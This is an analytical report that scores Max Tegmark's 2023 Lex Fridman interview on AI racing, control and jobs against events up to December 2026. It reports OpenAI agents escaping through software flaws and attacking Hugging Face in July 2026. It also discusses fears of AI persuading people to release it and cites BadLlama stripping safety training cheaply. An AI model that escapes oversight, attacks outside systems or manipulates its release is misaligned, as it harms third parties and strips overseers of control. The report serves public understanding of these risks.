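# Max Tegmark's 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, checked against later events

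## The interview, the pause letter and Tegmark's change of position

On 13 April 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman released episode 371, a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology for about 25 years before moving his research to machine learning around 2016. He has written two popular books, *Our Mathematical Universe* and *Life 3.0* (2017), the second about the future of AI. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear war, engineered biology and AI. A few weeks before the episode, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, and Tegmark spent much of the conversation defending it. In the conversation he made many claims about the race to build AI, about controlling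 it and about jobs. By December 2026, many of them could be checked against later events.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to begin an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers could not agree on a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

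Fortune (2023) reported, when the letter had just over 1,100 signatures, that laboratories could continue developing and refining their existing systems during the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) added that the pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research, since only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything larger than GPT-4.

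The letter gave no method for verifying a pause, as Fortune pointed out, and did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested measuring this by the total computation in a training run, but named no threshold. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months. By its own account, then, FLI intended the pause to get rivals to start coordinating and did not expect them to finish in that time. No general pause followed.

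Fridman said in his introduction to the episode that more than 50,000 people had signed the pause letter, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows 31,810 signatures on its page. Signature counts do not normally fall by a third, so the higher figure probably counts everything people submitted and the lower one what remained after checking. FLI had reason to check because someone shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. FLI says on one of its letter pages that it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review signatures, so the lower figure is the better one to cite.

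### The episode and its date

The Lex Fridman Podcast's page for the episode divides it into chapters on alien civilisations, *Life 3.0*, the letter, keeping control of AI, regulation, job automation, Elon Musk, open source, how AI might kill everyone, consciousness, nuclear winter and questions for a future AI. The audio timestamps are about five minutes and forty seconds later than the video timestamps throughout. The letter chapter, for example, starts at 31:25 in the audio and at 25:47 in the video.

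The date of the recording is harder to establish. According to one listener's summary, Fridman recorded the interview a few hours before FLI published the letter. But in the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, and tells Fridman "you said you interviewed him recently". Fridman released that interview on 30 March, when the letter was already in the news. He could have recorded it some days earlier, so the listener may still be right. Tegmark also mentions a recent *New York Times* article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, which was published on 24 March, so the conversation took place no earlier than that. Late March fits all of this evidence, and early April is possible.

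Fridman recorded the spoken introduction after the interview. In it he reads out a passage that he attributes to the letter, but the passage comes from FLI's list of questions and answers, which FLI published on 31 March. The number of signatures he gives therefore doesn't show how much of the public reaction Tegmark had seen by the time of the interview.

The automatic transcripts in circulation garble names (Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, becomes "Sandra pachai") and often run the two voices together, so a short quotation may be a word or two off, and a reader can easily credit Tegmark with an argument of Fridman's. For instance, Fridman presents the case for releasing AI early and often while it is still fairly weak, passing on the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tegmark answers with a list of things developers should never have done. A machine-made summary of the Lex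 Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development* even names Altman as the guest at one point.

### From a wisdom race to a slowdown

Tegmark's public work on AI began with a New Year's resolution. According to Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution…*, he resolved on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about things he was not trying to fix. A conference in Puerto Rico and FLI's first open letter on AI followed. The letter asked for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to stop developing it.

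Tegmark described the aim as a "wisdom race", in which people's wisdom in managing AI had to grow faster than AI's power. That could be achieved by speeding up the wisdom or slowing down the power, and for years he argued only for speeding up the wisdom. In 2018, on the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark: Life 3.0*, he warned that a machine more intelligent than people, with different goals, would get its way. He complained that company people on discussion panels always said there was nothing to worry about. But he did not propose slowing AI's development. He said people should decide what future they wanted and then work on the obstacles, and he hoped for "AGI that doesn't overpower us, but that empowers us".

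By early 2021 Tegmark was alarmed about how AI was being built. In episode 155 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark: AI and Physics*, he described two routes to human-level AI. One was to keep building bigger systems that nobody understood, which he called "such a reckless thing to do". The other, which his MIT group was pursuing, used a neural network only as an intermediate step. Researchers would train it to do something well, then extract what it had learned into a form that people could read and, where safety depended on it, prove things about. His group's program AI Feynman did this for physics. Given tables of numbers generated from 100 well-known equations, it recovered all 100. He wanted far more money for safety research and for several approaches at once, on the model of the Manhattan Project, which tried four ways of enriching uranium. He also thought there was time to do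 this, saying "the good news is the century is long".

Tegmark had lost that confidence by July 2022, when 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, published the interview by Wiblin and Harris. He had hoped that capable AI would be hard to build, leaving more years for safety work, and that whoever built it would understand it. Instead, developers had built it by adding data and computing power to fairly simple designs, and he called this "the worst-case scenario". He still did not ask for a halt. There was too much money in AI, and he found it "hard to envision a situation where we as a species decide to stop".

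Nine months later he was asking for exactly that, and he gave Fridman three reasons. Capabilities had "gone faster than a lot of people thought", policy had gone more slowly than he and his colleagues expected, and "even the technical AI safety has gone slower". Much safety research, he said, had counted on large language models (systems trained to predict text, such as GPT-4) stalling before they reached human level, so that developers would have to turn to designs they could understand and perhaps prove safe. If language models could reach human level after all, that research was preparing for the wrong kind of system. He remained "quite confident" that people could build safe and powerful AI, but not at the companies' speed, and he said this was why "we need a little more time".

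Tegmark's position arguably did not change much. His diagnosis was at least two years old. In the episode he still promotes his research programme of machine-checked proofs and extracting readable programs from neural networks, and he wants a serious safety effort at every university that teaches computer science. He had also campaigned before, helping to make *Slaughterbots*, a film against autonomous weapons that drew millions of views, and FLI had lobbied on the European Union's AI Act.

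Before the pause letter, Tegmark had never campaigned against training more capable general-purpose AI, and in 2022 he could hardly picture anyone agreeing to stop it. His support for a pause was a real change in both his remedy and his view of what was politically possible, and I would give that change more weight than the continuity in his worries. The change came before the interview. FLI dates the letter 22 March, and Tegmark had stopped believing there was ample time by the previous summer. He explains his reasons at length in the conversation with Fridman.

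Tegmark kept his new position and went on to demand more. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which it dates 22 September 2025 and made public that October, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Unlike the six-month pause, the prohibition has no end date, and those who want to build the technology have to show that the conditions hold. The 2023 letter contained an early form of this demand, saying that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". FLI lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than four times the pause letter's total. Tegmark has since debated the prohibition with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence: To Ban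 or Not to Ban?*

In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum to an AI company, Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. A month later, the Pro-Human AI Declaration set out a coalition's request for AI that amplifies people's abilities and does not replace them in ever more roles. Tegmark had expressed a similar hope to Fridman in 2018, but the means of pursuing it had since changed from research grants to prohibition.

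### Definitions and scoring

Several of Tegmark's claims depend on the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he has not always used in the same sense. In 2018 he defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and AGI as a machine that can do everything as well as people can. He added that the biggest change would come when machines outdid people at AI research, even if people were still better at knitting, because progress would then no longer depend on human working speed. In its 2023 answers, FLI used a slightly looser test, systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". The verdicts below use a still looser definition, in which AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Verdicts that would change under Tegmark's stricter wording are identified in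 the text.

His claims in the episode are of different kinds, and each kind needs its own test.

| Kind of claim | Example from the episode | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | No date for AGI in the chapters before consciousness | The event happens by the date | The date passes without it |
| Conditional forecast | If companies build AGI very soon as a black box, they will lose control of it | The condition comes about and the result follows | The condition comes about and the result does not follow |
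| Claim of fact | By 2023 policy and safety research had fallen behind capabilities | Evidence from the time, or later disclosures, support it | The same kinds of evidence contradict it |
| Recommendation | Pause training above GPT-4 for six months | Developers or governments act on it, and its stated reasons hold up | They ignore it, or its stated reasons fail |

"Borne out" means that the evidence up to December 2026 fully meets the test. "Partly borne out" means that only some of a claim's separable parts hold, or that the claim was right about the direction but wrong about the scale. "Not borne out" requires evidence against the claim, since a lack of evidence for it proves little. "Undecided" applies when a claim's conditions have not yet come about, or when the evidence is thin or mixed. Verdicts cover the factual reasons behind a recommendation but not the recommendation itself, because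 good advice can go unheeded.

Tegmark told Fridman that people would "quite soon" meet an alien intelligence of their own making, and that this new species would soon surpass human cognitive abilities. Because he gave no date, the forecast can hardly be proved wrong by December 2026, though it could come true by then. This favours Tegmark, so a verdict of "undecided" should give him no credit.

This report gives no verdicts on the passages about extraterrestrial life, consciousness and nuclear winter, because they have little bearing on the race, control or jobs.

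## Could companies and countries slow down together?

Tegmark said no AI company had slowed down because none could do it alone. He thought the people who ran the leading companies were mostly idealists, and that competition pushed them to go faster than they wanted. He called this kind of competition "Moloch", after *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that the Lex Fridman Podcast lists among the works mentioned in the episode. In such a competition, each party does what all of them would rather avoid. For example, fishing crews empty a sea they all depend on because whatever one crew leaves, the others will take.

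According to a machine-made summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Tegmark thought people had often beaten Moloch, for example with laws and arms control treaties. Shareholders could replace an executive who slowed down alone. But if the public pressured the whole industry at once, he argued, the companies could stop together without losing ground to each other.

### A game between two laboratories

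The argument can be stated more precisely as a game in which two laboratories, A and B, each choose to pause or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing gives A more either way, and B's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. Trust does not help, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing. Something outside the game, such as a law or public anger, has to change the payoffs.

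Tegmark also told Fridman that the contest was a "suicide race" and not an arms race, because everybody loses if anybody loses control of the technology. To add this risk to the game, suppose that any racing, by one laboratory or both, has probability p of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A lone racer can then expect 4(1 − p), its paused rival 1 − p, and two racers 2(1 − p) each. A joint pause is still worth 3 to each laboratory, so racing alone beats it only if 4(1 − p) is greater than 3, or p is below 1/4.

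When p is above 1/4, a laboratory that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. If it expects its rival to race, it does best by racing, because it faces the danger either way and racing gives it 2(1 − p) while pausing gives it 1 − p. Both laboratories pausing is stable, and so is both racing, so the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A should pause when q is greater than (1 − p)/(3p). A needs to be about 78% sure that B will pause when p is 0.3, but only about 33% sure when p is 0.5.

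Each laboratory acts on its own estimate of p, whatever the true figure. A laboratory that puts the danger at 5% will race, and its rival then has reason to race as well. The game also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer instead adds a lot to the danger by making the first one hurry, a company can do good by stopping even when its rival carries on.

### What the companies did in 2023

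A six-month pause starting when FLI published its letter would have lasted until late September 2023. OpenAI came closest to observing one, though it never agreed to do so. In mid-April, Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was doing other work on top of GPT-4. In November, he told the Financial Times that the company was working on GPT-5.

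In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released that December. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Gemini model took about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Google was therefore very probably training a system above the letter's limit during the months the pause was meant to cover. The largest known models released in those months were smaller than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM 2 used about a third of GPT-4's computation, and that Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, used less than a fifth. Restraint probably doesn't explain their smaller size, since large models take many months to train and test.

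Elon Musk signed the letter but also started a competing AI company, xAI. He had incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it in July. His behaviour fits Tegmark's picture of a man trapped in a race he dislikes, but it would equally fit a latecomer who wanted the leaders to wait.

That September, Tegmark described the letter's aim more modestly than he had to Fridman. In the interview, he had hoped it would create enough public pressure for the whole sector to pause together. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes him as saying "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI should go full steam ahead. He told The Guardian (2023) that the letter had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to hearings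 in the US Senate and a coming summit in Britain.

The later account came after the pause had failed, when it was convenient to claim a modest aim. But Tegmark had said in 2022 that he could hardly picture people deciding to stop, so his low expectations are believable. He probably argued for the pause he wanted while expecting only a debate. The letter started a debate but did not produce the coordinated pause he had described to Fridman.

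The evidence that company leaders wanted to slow down in 2023 is weaker than it looks. Tegmark told The Guardian that many of them had privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". Nobody else can check those conversations, and executives have reason to sound sympathetic when talking to a campaigner. At least one leader has since said he disagreed with the idea at the time.

### What they did in 2026

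That leader is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Kaplan was making Tegmark's argument from inside a company, and using it to justify dropping a safety commitment. Critics still held the decision against Anthropic when The Next Web (November 2026) published *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

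In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement said that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Tegmark had reported this view from private conversations in 2023, and the signatories were now stating it publicly. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

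On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face. He proposed that, first, each company give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have; second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace; and third, governments try to reach terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

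In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying these problems in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other leaders thought the same, they were racing in 2023 because they saw little reason to stop, and more public pressure would not have freed them to take a pause they already wanted.

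The leaders of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk replied first ("Dario is right"), followed by Altman and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the details still needed work. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That supports Tegmark's point about shareholders. Altman also promised to accept outside oversight similar to Anthropic's, according to AFP and Reuters reports in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

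Endorsing an essay is easy, and a slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial racing was dangerous but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their support for a slowdown was an attempt to capture the regulators.

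Coordination also brought a legal risk that Tegmark's argument left out. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies six days after the essay appeared, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the court decides, companies that agree to hold back a product risk such suits, so public approval alone may not be enough to let them stop together.

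In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) for research on improving later models. Anthropic did not make either delay conditional on rivals doing the same first.

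Anthropic's six-week training delay seems too small to contradict the claim that no company can pause alone. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research throughout, and much of the progress comes from research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for as long as AI progress was accelerating, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

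Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the same model, the effect would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this indefensible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to an 84-day delay. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

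Anthropic has shown that a leading company can delay when doing so means giving up little. Nobody has yet tried a delay that means giving up a lot, and the company most willing to slow down says it needs its rivals to be bound as well. The events of 2026 therefore weaken the literal wording of Tegmark's claim that leaders want to slow down but cannot do it alone, but they support its substance. The claim is partly borne out, since it describes several leaders well in 2026, but for 2023 it rests mostly on his word.

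Events have not supported the claim that public pressure would let the companies pause together. By September 2023 Tegmark could cite a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but no pause followed. In 2026 the pressure was much stronger. Berkowitz describes a public hostile to data centres and legislators eager to act before the midterm elections, and suggests that the leaders were trying to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. The leaders responded with joint endorsements and promises of oversight. A defender of the claim could say that the pressure has still not been strong enough, but unless they specify how much would be enough, that reply would excuse any failure.

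### Whether China could catch up, and whether it would agree to slow down

Tegmark gave two answers to the objection that a pause in the United States would let China overtake it. He said that China could not catch up in six months, and that its government would not want to race because an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as much as anyone else.

The six-month claim holds up well for 2023, although no pause took place to test it directly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that at the end of 2023 the best American model scored 17.5 percentage points higher than the best Chinese model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 was still among the strongest American models then, so the gap gives a fair idea of where China would have stood if American companies had stopped at GPT-4.

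The gap on the same exam then narrowed to 0.3 points by the end of 2024. Such exams can't distinguish between models once all of them score highly, but the Stanford report found a similar trend in a public ranking where users vote on pairs of answers. The top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

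None of this refutes Tegmark's 2023 claim, which was about a pause that would have ended that autumn, but his argument is weaker now. A six-month American pause in 2026 would use up most of a seven-month lead if Chinese laboratories kept working. In his plan, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because any further slowdown would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than a lead of this size could cover, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

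Tegmark told Fridman that the Chinese government had jailed a scientist for experiments on human embryos that it considered too risky. In September 2023 he told Albergotti that the US-China problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He also said China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had. Both examples show that the Chinese government is willing to restrain people at home, but they are weaker evidence that it would agree to hold back a technology in which it is competing with the United States.

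The best evidence for his view came in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation. The United States and China had also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

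In terms of the game, the Qiushi essay suggests that some people close to the Chinese leadership put p fairly high. But it gives an American laboratory little assurance about what Chinese laboratories will do. They have kept developing models, including the strongest that anyone can download and run. When the American executives called for a slower pace in September, Berkowitz noted that nothing similar was happening in China.

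The United States has given China little assurance either. Asked about a slowdown that month, President Trump told reporters that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", The Times of Israel reported. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei prefers to pursue talks while keeping controls on chip exports. No one has yet offered Beijing a slowdown that binds both sides, so the claim that China would accept one remains undecided.

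### Whether rules follow once experts have written them

Tegmark was also optimistic about regulation. According to the summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he thought experts from universities and elsewhere could quickly work out guardrails for AI, and that persuading policymakers to adopt them was becoming quite easy. Companies could then keep competing, knowing that the same rules applied to all of them.

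The European Union has done most to bear this out, though in the opposite order. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and independent experts later filled in much of the detail by helping to write the code of practice that explains how to comply. Since August 2025 the Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. It presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Developers of models in this group must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

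Expert drafting left some questions open. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, not for the models inside them. LawAI argues that reading the definition literally could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty.

The United States has chosen voluntary arrangements. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government began the reviews in early August, and The Times of Israel reported in September that their scope remained unclear.

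On 29 September companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. FLI had asked for outside audits in the pause letter, about three and a half years before companies made even a voluntary commitment to them.

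In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Policymakers around the world were also still divided in September over how to balance safety and innovation, White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models but expects disputes over every decision, because the science of assessing the risks is still immature. Experts have therefore not finished the work that Tegmark thought they could do quickly. His claim about policymakers is partly borne out, because Europe made binding rules with experts' help, though the United States has so far settled for promises.

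## What he said about the technology and its control

### Code, the internet, psychology and agents

Tegmark listed things that safety researchers had long told developers never to do with a powerful AI, and his refrain was "oops we've done that". The researchers had warned against teaching it to write code, because an AI that can program can help build a better AI, and against connecting it to the internet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had also argued against teaching it human psychology, above all how to manipulate people.

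According to the summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he also regretted that companies sold access to GPT-4 through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. GPT-4 on its own was an "oracle" that only answered questions, but anyone with access could write a program that called it repeatedly to build an agent that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

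Most of this was already true at the time of the interview. GPT-4 wrote code, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on it, searched the web. Tegmark forecast that agents would come next, followed by AI that speeds up AI research.

This forecast has been borne out, and the agents came almost at once. AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 write its own next prompt, appeared on 30 March 2023. By July 2026 OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

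AI-assisted research took longer to arrive. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing by Anthropic for that figure. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development is more relevant. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason to treat it as rough.

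Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested research judgement more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 experts. Each model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

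Tegmark expected a gradual acceleration, with each generation of tools shortening the work on the next, and he compared the later stages to a population explosion. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that AI carried out the whole cycle and each round sped up the next. A 26% share of the work is far from that. If AI did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To make it five times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work. The real speed-up could be larger than 1.35, since people also use AI in the work they lead themselves, or smaller, since experiments still have to wait for computing power. The forecast that AI would help to build better AI has come true, but it is not yet known whether this will lead to an explosion that people cannot moderate.

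His warning about psychology has less evidence behind it. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he feared that the skill at influencing people that social media algorithms had learned for profit would eventually help AI talk people into releasing it. AI can be persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that when the model debated people online and had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that were not ties. But the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 got out through software flaws and did not have to persuade anyone, so his warning is neither confirmed nor refuted.

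### How many steps a transformer can reason

GPT-4 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Tegmark told Fridman that information passes through it in only one direction, so it can do logic only a certain number of steps deep. A recurrent network has loops that feed its results back in for further processing. He found it remarkable that a one-way design could reason as well as it did.

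He was right about a single pass through the model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and nothing from layer 50 can return to layer 10. In a model with 100 layers, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore 100 layers long. A longer text adds work that the model does in parallel but does not lengthen the chain.

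Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made the limit exact in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass.

But a language model makes a new pass for each token it writes, then reads that token as part of its input on the next pass, so a result from the top layer gets back to the bottom layer as text. The model can use this as a loop when it writes out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could take a million layer steps in sequence (100 × 10,000). That is an upper limit, because each token carries little information back (at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000)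 and much of what a model writes won't advance the reasoning.

Feng, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that, under a similar conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem if it has to answer arithmetic problems immediately. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the derivation. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but they don't establish that training will find them.

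In practice, training has found good ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples raised a Google model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write long chains of thought before answering. o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

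Soon after the episode, a listener suggested in the forum thread *Max Tegmark on Existential Risk and a Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Training* that programs like AutoGPT might supply the missing recurrence through outside storage and feedback. Tegmark's claim is partly borne out. He described the architecture correctly but underestimated what it could do.

Tegmark also expected a different design to replace large language models. He thought they stored facts inefficiently and that small fixes would bring large gains. Once people or AI had used them to build better technology, he expected the systems he feared to look "nothing like a large language model". That expectation has not held for the systems that had alarmed people by December 2026. The models in the July escape were language models that reasoned in written words, although tools, memory and trial-and-error training had made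 them very different from GPT-4. Tegmark could still be right about a later superintelligence.

### Whether GPT-4 was too dangerous to give away

Tegmark opposed open-sourcing GPT-4, even though he is a professor at MIT, which Madhav's *Summary* of the episode calls the cradle of the open-source movement. According to the *Summary*, he argued that the potential harm had come to outweigh the benefit of having many outsiders find and fix problems. He worried less about misinformation and cyberattacks than about someone using the model as a "bootloader" for a more powerful AI. Later in 2023, he compared sharing open models to distributing blueprints for biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*.

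OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights (the trained parameters), but other developers caught up. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1. Its largest version scored about 87% on the MMLU exam, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The best open-weight models are now far better than GPT-4 and trail the strongest closed models by only months.

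People have misused open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that relied on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands, and linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Safeguards on open weights are also easy to remove. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's models for under $200. But no public investigation has traced a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model, or found that anyone used one to start a runaway AI. A US government review in July 2024 concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights.

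The July 2026 escape did not start with a public release either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Later events have not supported Tegmark's claim about GPT-4. Models as capable as GPT-4 have been freely available for more than two years and have caused real but limited harm. The comparison is imperfect, because a release in March 2023 would have given defenders less time to prepare. His underlying argument, that developers should not publish models above some level of capability, still holds, because nobody can recall published weights if a later model turns out to exceed that level.

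### A small checker for a large proof

Tegmark said people could trust an AI much more intelligent than they are by making it prove that it is safe and having a simple program check the proof. He wanted computers to refuse to run any code that came without a proof of its trustworthiness, the reverse of antivirus software, which blocks code that it detects as bad.

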